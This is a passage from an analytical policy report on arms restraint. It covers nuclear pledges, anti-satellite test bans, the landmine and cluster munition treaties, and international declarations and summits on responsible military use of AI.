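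The pledges of 1991 were made quickly, but they contained no inspections. A treaty on tactical warheads would have required inspectors to count objects small enough to fit in a truck, and might have taken years to negotiate. The United States kept a large share of the nuclear warheads for its sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and did not decide to retire them until 2010. Russia never gave a full public account of what it had destroyed. It still has up to 2,000 tactical warheads by the Pentagon's estimate, while the United States deploys about 100 in Europe, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*.

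Nobody has formally cancelled the pledges, but Russia has found a new use for such weapons. In May 2026 it and Belarus practised delivering nuclear munitions together, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a research and advocacy group in Seoul. The deepest cuts in this history came when both sides wanted to get rid of the weapons. The lack of a legal commitment has mattered more since one of them stopped wanting that.

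### Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from the earth and hit a satellite. The collision scatters debris that can damage any other spacecraft. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia destroyed one of its own in November 2021, creating more than 1,500 such pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

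The United States gave up less than the announcement might suggest. It had already hit a satellite with a ship-launched missile in 2008, and the pledge allows it to keep that missile, test it against an empty point in space, and develop other ways of disabling satellites, such as jamming. The United States also relies heavily on satellites for communications, navigation and missile warning, so it benefits more than most countries from having less debris in orbit.

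The pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests is unusually easy to check, because radars and telescopes in many countries can see the debris. Canada followed the United States within a month, and by the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, all of them Western except Japan, South Korea and Costa Rica. Most had no such missiles to test. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained.

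Russia and China objected that the resolution left the United States free to build other space weapons, and said they preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in orbit. The objection has some merit, but it also suits their interests, because either country could gain a lot in a war by destroying American satellites and would probably not want limits on testing. Neither is known to have carried out another destructive test up to the end of 2025. The norm may have some influence on them, or they may have already learned what they needed from earlier tests. Many years can pass between such tests, so a few years without one is only weak evidence that the norm has had an effect.

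### Do cuts by nuclear powers discourage proliferation?

Nuclear restraint can also influence countries that have no nuclear weapons but might want them. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) finds that American officials since Eisenhower's time have regarded a comprehensive test ban as vital for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and hoped that a treaty would increase the pressure on China in particular. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, had predicted in 1962 that China would continue its programme whatever Moscow did. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the three governments signed their treaty.

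The 1963 treaty's failure to stop China doesn't settle whether disarmament by some states restrains others, because China was determined to get the bomb and the treaty involved little disarmament. The general argument is that the NPT is a bargain in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. If they keep that promise, other governments should be more willing to accept stricter inspections or join sanctions against a violator. Cuts may also make nuclear weapons seem less like a mark of great-power status, which would help officials who oppose building them.

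Sceptics reply that governments want nuclear weapons mainly because of their enemies. Pakistan built a bomb because India had one, and a smaller American arsenal would not have changed that. Deep cuts could even encourage proliferation if allies such as South Korea or Poland began to doubt that the United States would protect them. On this view, a government that complains about slow disarmament is often making an excuse to resist rules it dislikes for other reasons.

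Jeffrey Knopf, an American political scientist, examined both sets of arguments in the journal *International Security* in 2012. He concluded that signs of a real commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation. He expected the effect to vary, because each government also considers its security, its trade and its relations with the suspected proliferator. In his account, disarmament helps at the margin but cannot by itself solve the hardest cases. Much of his case rests on reasoning about how governments are likely to respond, so it is plausible but hard to quantify.

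In a 2016 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, tested whether the size of the American nuclear arsenal since 1945 was related to what other countries did. He looked at whether they explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, and how they voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council. After controlling statistically for other influences, such as a country's wealth and the threats it faced, he found no relationship between the number of American warheads and any of these outcomes.

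History supports the same conclusion. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023. During that time, India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons, while South Africa built six and then dismantled them. It is hard to see that American cuts influenced any of those decisions.

Kroenig's result supports only cautious conclusions. His data cover many countries, but they all face the same American arsenal in a given year, so the data contain only one series of warhead numbers. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the cuts from other changes at the time, such as the end of the Cold War. Very few states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, which leaves few cases for a statistical model to use. The number of warheads is also a poor measure of commitment to disarmament, since other states may be unimpressed by a government that scraps thousands of obsolete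 weapons while designing new ones.

Knopf's argument also predicts more diplomatic support for the rules, which Kroenig measured only in part, because Security Council votes capture the views of only fifteen states at a time. In 1995, for instance, the members of the NPT agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and as part of the same package the nuclear powers promised to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Many governments had asked for such a promise. They might have agreed to the extension without it, but if the promise helped win their support, a count of new nuclear states would not show that.

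On balance, the evidence gives little support to the claim that nuclear cuts dissuade a government that wants the bomb. It better supports the more modest claim that restraint makes other governments more willing to help enforce the rules. Sethi and Samudra go further and argue that non-proliferation cannot last without disarmament. They also think that when nuclear-armed states attack non-nuclear ones, other non-nuclear states will reconsider their security. If they are right, whether a non-nuclear state expects to be attacked may matter more to it than whether the nuclear powers have a few hundred warheads more or fewer.

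### Nuclear restraint in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules. Inspections stopped in 2020, and data exchanges ended when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department still told Congress in early 2025 that it was highly confident there had been no large-scale breach in 2024, though Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads. The United States could apparently still detect a large violation without inspections or data exchanges, and Russia either saw no need for one or did not want to be caught.

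Russia has offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States does too. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider this at the NPT conference in spring 2026. The American delegation talked instead about China's build-up and said it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers on transparency, risk reduction and testing. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thought that proposal too vague to produce results. Sethi and Samudra cite figures showing that China has added roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023. A bilateral cap therefore restrains the United States while China's arsenal grows, which makes it harder to win support for one in Washington than it was in 2010.

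Kimball wrote in June that, for the first time since 1972, there were no agreed limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, and that there were no negotiations among any of the nuclear-armed states. The second point may be out of date, because the United States, Russia and China have since held their first three-way summit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, published an expert's reaction to the summit on 20 November.

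The restraint on nuclear testing is older and has held up better. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, shortly before Congress imposed a moratorium, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested one this century. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban testing permanently, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States.

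On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department would run any such test, said a few days later that the plans did not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin nevertheless responded to the announcement by telling his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, although none of the five recognised nuclear powers had openly resumed nuclear explosions.

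In June 2026 Kimball still described a return to testing as a threat. He reports that most NPT members insisted on keeping language against it in the conference's final draft, despite strong American opposition. France also persuaded the United States and the United Kingdom to join it in backing talks on how to monitor nuclear test sites to detect explosions of any size. Detecting small explosions also troubled Eisenhower's negotiators. Seismographs are far better than they were in 1959, but some explosions are still too small to detect from a distance, and a government that suspects its rivals of such tests has a reason to seek its own.

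### What separates the steps that others matched?

McDonnell compared the test moratorium with two other attempts at nuclear cooperation from the early Cold War. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft fly over each other's territory, but Moscow rejected the idea within two weeks. In the second attempt, which succeeded, Washington opened the way to the NPT between 1964 and 1966 by keeping its nuclear weapons in allied countries under American guard and dropping its plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet. The fleet would have added little to NATO's strength, and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have noticed it. McDonnell concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when their leaders think decades ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide.

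These conditions explain the moratorium well. It held while leaders in Washington thought they could monitor it and hoped for a permanent ban, and it failed as they lost confidence in detection and the Berlin crisis made them focus on the short term. The conditions don't fit all of the later cases, because the ability to monitor a commitment did not always determine whether rivals joined it. The Soviet Union matched the withdrawals of 1991 even though nobody could monitor them properly, while Russia and China have not joined the pledge on anti-satellite tests, which almost anyone can monitor.

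The rival's own preferences explain more. In 1991 Moscow had its own urgent reasons to collect its tactical weapons, and Bush's announcement let it do so without appearing weak. In 1969 the Soviet military still wanted biological weapons, so it kept them and exploited a treaty that had no inspections. Russia and China today want to be able to threaten American satellites. Western restraint seems to have worked best as a way to coordinate when both sides would rather be without a weapon and each needs a sign that the other will stop too, much as in the Stag Hunt described earlier. In such cases, verification matters mostly for how long the arrangement lasts, because a government's preferences can change, as Moscow's have since 1991.

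Allies are easier to persuade than rivals. Most of the governments that joined the pledge on anti-satellite tests already agreed with Washington and had no such weapons to dismantle. Their support may isolate a country that refuses to join, but it doesn't show that the country is restraining itself.

Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and they aren't representative. In each, the United States gave up something its leaders had come to think they could do without or, in 1958, suspended nuclear testing when doing so might have preserved its lead. None involved a weapon American commanders regarded as essential for the next war, as many now regard drones that can find targets on their own. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how Russia or China would respond if the United States gave up a weapon it considered essential.

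## Can a treaty restrain military powers that stay outside it?

In the 1990s a group of mostly Western governments banned anti-personnel landmines without waiting for the United States, Russia and China, which all wanted to keep the weapons. The governments hoped the ban would still influence those three countries. A similar treaty against cluster munitions followed in 2008. People who want a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite both treaties as models.

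### Two bans negotiated outside the CCW

Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to seek a total ban. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW agreed only on tighter restrictions, because they decided by consensus and every state that relied on mines had a veto. Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. On the last day Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to negotiate a treaty and return to sign it by the end of 1997.

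Austria wrote the first draft of the Ottawa Treaty, and Norway hosted the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, where two-thirds of the participants could adopt a text. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and a delay of up to nine years. It could have insisted on these terms in the CCW, but in Oslo the other participants refused them, and President Clinton kept the United States out of the treaty, although he had called for a ban three years earlier. That December 122 states signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members must stop using, making, storing and trading anti-personnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains.

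Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie in fields like mines. After CCW member states failed in November 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban, Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention in Dublin. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but gave them up during the Dublin talks. The United States, Russia and China did not take part.

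This approach made it harder to agree on a weaker ban that the major military powers would accept. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, tried to get the CCW to ban cluster munitions made before 1980. The ban would have covered millions of weapons in countries that had no intention of joining the stricter Convention on Cluster Munitions. About fifty governments, mostly members of that convention, refused because they thought a weaker treaty would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. The attempt failed, and no treaty specifically on cluster munitions binds the three powers.

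### What members gave up and outsiders did

The landmine figures below come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The cluster munition figures come from Mines Action Canada and DanChurchAid's *Cluster munitions continue to harm civilians as global progress faces new challenges* (2026).

| | Landmine treaty (1997) | Cluster munitions convention (2008) |
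|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |
| Stocks that members destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million bomblets |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, by mines and other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

Members have largely done what they promised. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a member using, making or transferring cluster munitions since joining. Nobody routinely inspects members' arsenals under either treaty. Instead, the landmine campaign publishes a yearly report, *Landmine Monitor*, which it describes as neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime. Its researchers collect public information, and this works fairly well because mines leave evidence in the ground.

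The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor counted about 25 victims a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013, but the 2025 total was 19 a day. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the mine ban treaty, accounted for half of that total, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine, which never joined the cluster munitions convention, recorded 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties. The harm is now concentrated where governments or armed groups ignore the bans, though some victims step on mines laid decades ago.

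For about thirty years, the United States behaved almost as if it had joined the landmine treaty. It had laid nearly 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, roughly a quarter of them anti-personnel. After that war, it used anti-personnel mines only once (in Afghanistan in 2002), made no new ones, exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and paid more for humanitarian mine clearance than any other country (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

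The treaty is not the only reason for American restraint on landmines. Congress stopped exports in 1992, five years before the signing, and after 2001 American troops mostly fought insurgents, against whom minefields were of little use. The best evidence of the treaty's influence dates from June 2014, when the Obama administration ended production and said it was looking for a way to join. Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path* notes that the administration announced this on the final day of a treaty conference in Mozambique, which suggests that it wanted the members' approval.

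That influence depended on who was president. The first Trump administration let commanders use mines anywhere, and in 2022 the Biden administration again limited them to Korea, according to *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021, since updated) by FCNL, a Quaker lobby group. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits and gave the decision back to commanders (Department of War, 2025). His order still bans mines that stay dangerous indefinitely and requires all others to self-destruct within 30 days.

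Hegseth's order cites the CCW's mines protocol, which the United States has joined, and does not mention the landmine treaty. The limits that survived the change of president were largely ones that the United States had accepted for itself. This is a good argument for weaker rules that great powers will join, but Russia has also joined the protocol, and neither treaty has restrained its use of mines in Ukraine. The contamination there reflects the most extensive use of mines in decades, according to Landmine Monitor passages quoted in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2024) records that in 2023 Russia also became the first country to vote against the UN's yearly resolution supporting the landmine ban.

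China has not joined the treaty, but it has usually voted for that resolution. In 2014 it told the campaign's researchers that it had fewer than five million anti-personnel mines, far below an older outside estimate of 110 million, though nobody could check either number. It has fought no major war since the treaty was signed, so its restraint has required little sacrifice.

### How stigma reached outsiders

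Part of the pressure came through allies. A member of the landmine treaty may not help another state do what the treaty forbids, and Norway had the United States remove the anti-personnel mines it stored there. The cluster munitions convention is more lenient and explicitly lets members fight alongside countries that use the weapon. Without that clause, several NATO governments would probably have stayed out. Allies did not always apply pressure. Some of the cluster munitions that the United States sent to Ukraine starting in 2023 came from an American depot in Germany, which is a member of the convention but did not stop the transfer.

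Pressure also came from banks and other investors. Belgium made it illegal in 2007 to invest in companies that make cluster munitions, about ten other countries adopted similar laws, and Norway's state pension fund sold its shares in several manufacturers. Cluster munitions were a minor product for large arms companies, but making them could deter investment in the whole firm. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. It blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting US government approval for exports, at a time when Saudi Arabia was dropping American cluster munitions on Yemen. The stigma affected a company in a country that never signed the convention, although politicians and customers seem to have mattered at least as much as banks.

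This pressure is weakest where the state owns the factories. Russian and North Korean arms plants don't depend on Belgian investors. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports evidence that North Korea has supplied Russia with cluster munitions. The pressure can also fade once a large buyer returns. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

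Landmines show a similar pattern. About fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch now counts 15 producers outside the Mine Ban Treaty. Legal exports almost stopped in the mid-1990s. But many governments and firms stopped making mines when few customers wanted them, so the decline makes the pressure on them look more effective than it was.

### Russia's neighbours withdraw

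Some Western governments have withdrawn from the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). That December, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first states to leave the landmine treaty, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026.

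All five governments pointed to Russia, arguing that a small army defending a long border needs to slow an attacker down, that Russia uses mines and cluster munitions freely, and that a defender should not rule out weapons its enemy will use. Lithuania made the same argument about cluster munitions, which it had never owned. Some of its allies in the region, including Poland and Finland, had never joined the convention banning them.

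These governments are preparing to acquire mines now that the treaty no longer binds them. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and its officials have said it might export some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the treaty in 2012.

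Critics doubt that anti-personnel mines are worth using. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, who said that nobody had presented data during Poland's withdrawal from the treaty to show that these mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. Military experts cited in the article credit several layers of obstacles together. That makes the mines' contribution hard to measure, but it doesn't show that they contributed nothing. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so countries facing the Russian threat can reach different decisions.

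Ukraine's case is more serious because it is still a member. Under the treaty, a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal, and in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor reports that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed mines that it drops from drones. The members expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

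The landmine treaty was meant to make outsiders behave more like members, but Russia, an outsider, instead influenced neighbouring members to leave. For these governments the ban turned out to be reciprocal restraint, which they kept while an invasion seemed unlikely and dropped when Russia showed how it would fight. War does not always push governments out, since Lebanon joined during the same period, in the middle of a conflict.

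### Two nuclear treaties and what they obtained

Groups of mostly non-Western states have tried the same approach with nuclear weapons, and have received very different responses from the nuclear powers. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Mexico promoted after the Cuban missile crisis, opened for signature in 1967 and bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. All 33 states in the region eventually joined.

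The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, has two protocols for outsiders. One asks countries that control territory in the region to keep nuclear weapons out of it. The other asks the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), China, France and the United Kingdom all ratified the second protocol between 1969 and 1979. Several attached statements that weaken it, for example by reserving the right to reconsider if a member attacks with the help of a nuclear power. The promise is still legally binding, unlike anything the campaign to ban landmines got from the United States or Russia.

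The five nuclear powers gave up little by agreeing to respect the Treaty of Tlatelolco. None of them planned to attack Latin America with nuclear weapons, and each gained from keeping its rivals' weapons out. The treaty still had some practical influence. When Britain later admitted that ships in its 1982 Falklands task force had carried nuclear depth charges, it insisted that the ships had stayed out of the islands' territorial waters and that Britain had not broken the treaty.

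The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is far stricter. It bans developing, testing, possessing and threatening to use nuclear weapons, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the campaign for it, and 122 states voted for the text in July 2017. It has been in force since January 2021. By December 2026, 75 states had joined, including Austria, Ireland, Malta and New Zealand, and another 26 had signed.

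All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which called on them to keep their weapons under human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. None of them has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign behind it, argues that it still influences them. She points to a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a broader French law on compensation for test victims. But victims had been making demands of both governments long before the treaty was adopted in 2017, and neither step limits an arsenal.

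The nuclear powers made their promises under the Treaty of Tlatelolco because it required only what they could easily give. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties contain no separate, less demanding promise for outsiders, who must either accept the whole ban or commit to nothing.

### How closely do autonomous weapons resemble landmines?

Groups like Landmine Monitor would have much less physical evidence of autonomous weapons than of landmines. A soldier can pick up a landmine, and a deminer can identify its type years later, but autonomy is often software that an army adds to a drone, gun turret or ship it already owns.

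Mines also seemed dispensable in 1997. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts since 1940 found none in which anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome. Commanders are unlikely to call autonomous drones dispensable. Poland and Finland now want landmines back, so they would probably be reluctant to give up a weapon their armies value more.

By the mid-1990s, mines had maimed so many people that campaigners could show ministers what the weapon did. Campaigners against autonomous weapons today have few confirmed cases in which one selected and attacked a civilian, partly because such cases are hard to confirm. Arms companies could also stop making cluster munitions at little cost, but a company that makes civilian software may not even know that an army has adapted it.

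Supporters of a treaty reply that the landmine ban also distinguishes between uses of the same weapon. The treaty allows the Claymore, an American mine that fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off by hand, but bans it if a tripwire does. The ban depends on whether the soldier or the victim triggers the explosion, which is close to the question of human control. Supporters also cite the CCW's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which came before any army had used them widely and still allowed the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit systems that attack people or behave unpredictably, and regulate the rest.

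This answers the objection that software is too widespread to define. It is less convincing on detection, because a setting in a targeting program isn't visible the way a tripwire is. It also leaves the problem of military value, since blinding lasers were easy to give up.

Supporters also say that waiting for Russia and the United States to join would let those two countries veto a treaty for everyone else. A treaty without them could still bind dozens of armies, make companies and investors more careful, and give critics inside the powers a standard to cite, much as the landmine treaty did in Washington for a time. Judging by the two weapons bans, it is reasonable to hope that a treaty would influence outside countries that sell to its members or fight alongside them. But the bans give little reason to expect Russia to hold back in a war, or to expect its neighbours to stay in the treaty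 if Russia does not.

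## What have the Political Declaration and the military AI summits achieved?

Since 2023, Western governments have relied mainly on the Political Declaration and the REAIM summit documents to try to influence how armies use AI. None of these texts bans a weapon, so their effect depends on whether they change how governments buy, test or use military AI.

### What the Declaration requires of an army

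Suppose an army wants to buy software that finds tanks in drone footage. If its government has endorsed the Declaration, ten measures apply to the purchase, according to AGORA's copy of the text. The army should make sure it can use the software lawfully, and a senior official should oversee the project. Engineers should define what the software is for, test it for that purpose and keep testing it while it is in service. Operators should learn the conditions in which it tends to fail, which might include snow. If it starts marking civilian vehicles as tanks, someone should notice and be able to shut it down.

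The Declaration's measures cover more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that payroll and recruitment software also count as military AI. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who worked on the Declaration, so their commentary is a good but not neutral guide to what its drafters meant.

The Declaration's commitment to legal review changes little for the more than 170 members of Additional Protocol I, which must already review new weapons. The Declaration goes further by also covering software that isn't itself a weapon, such as a program that suggests targets. But endorsers agree only to take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", and Steene and Jenks count training in the law of war, or a procedure for reporting violations, among those steps. A government outside the protocol could therefore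 endorse the Declaration without reviewing anything.

The Political Declaration's measure on senior oversight would be new for more governments. The Pentagon already requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but a defence ministry without such a procedure would have to create one. The measure covers developing and deploying AI but not using it, so it doesn't require a minister or general to approve strikes.

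Testing is probably the most expensive part, because an army needs engineers, realistic data and somewhere to run trials. Steene and Jenks expect more rigorous tests where a failure would do more harm. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the army should also check that its safety features still work. Defence staff should be able to audit the data and methods behind the software, but Steene and Jenks add that nobody outside the defence establishment needs this access. Rivals would therefore learn nothing from the audits. Auditing matters more to a country that buys its software abroad, since its staff can't audit it unless the seller opens its records.

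Armies already train people to use their equipment, so the training measure's main addition is its warning about automation bias. The last measure calls for safeguards against failure. Steene and Jenks cite space rockets with automatic self-destruct systems, which can react to a fault faster than a person. Switching off a system that isn't working as intended is only one of the safeguards the Declaration mentions, and it is harder to guarantee for a drone designed to keep attacking after it loses its radio link.

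The United States had to change very little because the declaration's first draft mostly restated US policy, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. NATO members had already adopted a principle on bias in nearly the same words as the declaration's. A government with no policy on military AI would need several new procedures, but it could decide for itself what counts as "appropriate". It could comply with all ten measures and still use a weapon that chooses human targets on its own, if it considered the weapon lawful, tested it and trained the people who launch it.

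### Who endorsed it

When the United States published the first draft of the Political Declaration in February 2023, no other government publicly signed it. The Biden administration spent the next nine months looking for support and revising the text, including removing a passage on nuclear weapons.

The number of governments endorsing the Political Declaration rose quickly in November 2023. Steene and Jenks give 32 on 1 November, and Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reports 46 by the middle of the month, including the United States. Vergun reported 47 soon afterwards. A Pentagon official put the number at 51 in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), and it had reached 54 by March 2024. The State Department listed 58 at the end of November 2024.

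CNAS notes that more than half of the endorsers in early 2024 were European, but they also included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic, which are not US treaty allies in the way that Japan and Britain are. The total is not far from Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states, but several of the states that matter most have not endorsed the declaration.

China has not endorsed the Declaration, although some reports say it has. South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* noted its absence in November 2023, and Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* also listed Russia and North Korea as missing. The mistake probably comes from the first REAIM summit, where China endorsed a different text. Israel and India, which both build armed drones, are not among the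 Declaration's endorsers either.

### Did the work continue under Trump?

The endorsing states promised to keep meeting, and at first they did. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries for two days, and the endorsers planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system works as intended. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, and Austria led the group on oversight.

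There is little public sign of this work since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration has not announced that it is leaving the Declaration. But the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee that October, does not mention the Declaration. It claims that the United States sets the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI and that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies are counterproductive.

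The State Department has also merged the bureau that managed the Declaration into a larger one, the under secretary responsible for arms control told the Senate (DiNanno, 2026). Officials may still be meeting quietly to continue the work, so a UN vote in December 2025 is clearer evidence of how Washington's attitude has changed. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, sponsored a resolution to hold informal talks on military AI, and the United States was one of only five countries to vote against it.

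The other endorsers could continue without the United States, since four other governments had agreed to lead working groups, but they don't seem to have publicly taken over the process. Like American policy on landmines, the Declaration has depended heavily on who is president.

### From The Hague to Nairobi

The REAIM summits have survived the American change of course, partly because a different government hosts each one.

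| Summit | Document | Main new content | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | *Call to Action* | A first joint text on military AI in general | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | *Blueprint for Action* | Principles on law, human responsibility and safeguards | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | *Pathways to Action* | Practical steps, such as audit trails and incident reports | 35 states at the summit and 45 by July 2026, without the United States or China |
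| Nairobi, 14–15 April 2027 | Not yet written | Planned focus on implementation | |

The Hague statement was short and general. Its signatories agreed to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. China endorsed this statement but not the one from Seoul, although Dawn describes the endorsers of both as "excluding China".

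The summit in The Hague also created an expert commission, which published its recommendations in September 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Before the Seoul summit, the Dutch and South Korean governments held consultations for five regions, which informed the *Blueprint*. The *Blueprint* set out principles rather than procedures. It also mentioned nuclear weapons, which lost it some support in Latin America.

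The A Coruña document, published by REAIM (2026), is the most practical of the three. An army that followed it would keep records of how it built and used each system, report incidents, and approve each system only for uses it had tested. Operators would practise with a system before using it in real operations. Each government would name an official to coordinate the work, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". The document also lists ways for governments to reassure each other, including sharing their legal review methods, visiting each other's research centres, running joint exercises and arranging how to communicate in a crisis.

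These steps are more specific than the Declaration's measures, but the commitment to them is weaker. The A Coruña document only invites governments, companies and others to act "as applicable", and it suggests visits only "where feasible and consistent with national security". A government that endorses it can therefore decline every visit and keep its legal reviews secret without breaking any commitment.

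### Why so few signed at A Coruña

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 endorsed the document on the day. Ten more endorsed it later, according to the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Of these 45 countries, 28 are Western. The other 17 include Japan, South Korea, Kenya, Singapore and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and buys most of its imported arms from China.

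The United States, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are the Western governments missing from the list. The five eastern European governments don't seem to oppose the idea, since all of them had co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI two months earlier. But four of them have left the landmine treaty, so they may be wary of anything that might limit their armies while Russia threatens them. Slow approval procedures at home could also explain why the five are missing.

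Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about what the relationship would look like in a few months or years, had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than those of the earlier summits, even though these were not legally binding.

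It is hard to tell which reason mattered more. The document's escape clauses suggest that its contents worried few governments. But 167 states had supported the UN resolution in December despite American opposition, so disagreeing with Washington does not always deter them. That resolution only arranged a meeting, though, which is easier to support than a list of things one's own defence ministry should do.

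Like the United States, China declined to endorse the text, though it sent a delegation and presented its own idea of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina 2026) reports other reasons that governments gave for not endorsing the earlier documents, collected at five regional consultations in 2025. Some had no national policy on military AI and didn't want to endorse an international text before they had one. A few saw the *Blueprint* only when they arrived in Seoul, too late to get approval from several ministries. Some wanted more help for countries that lack computing power and expertise. Others distrusted an initiative they saw as Western-led and worried about double standards. Many of the governments that did not endorse the *Blueprint* still took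 part in the consultations.

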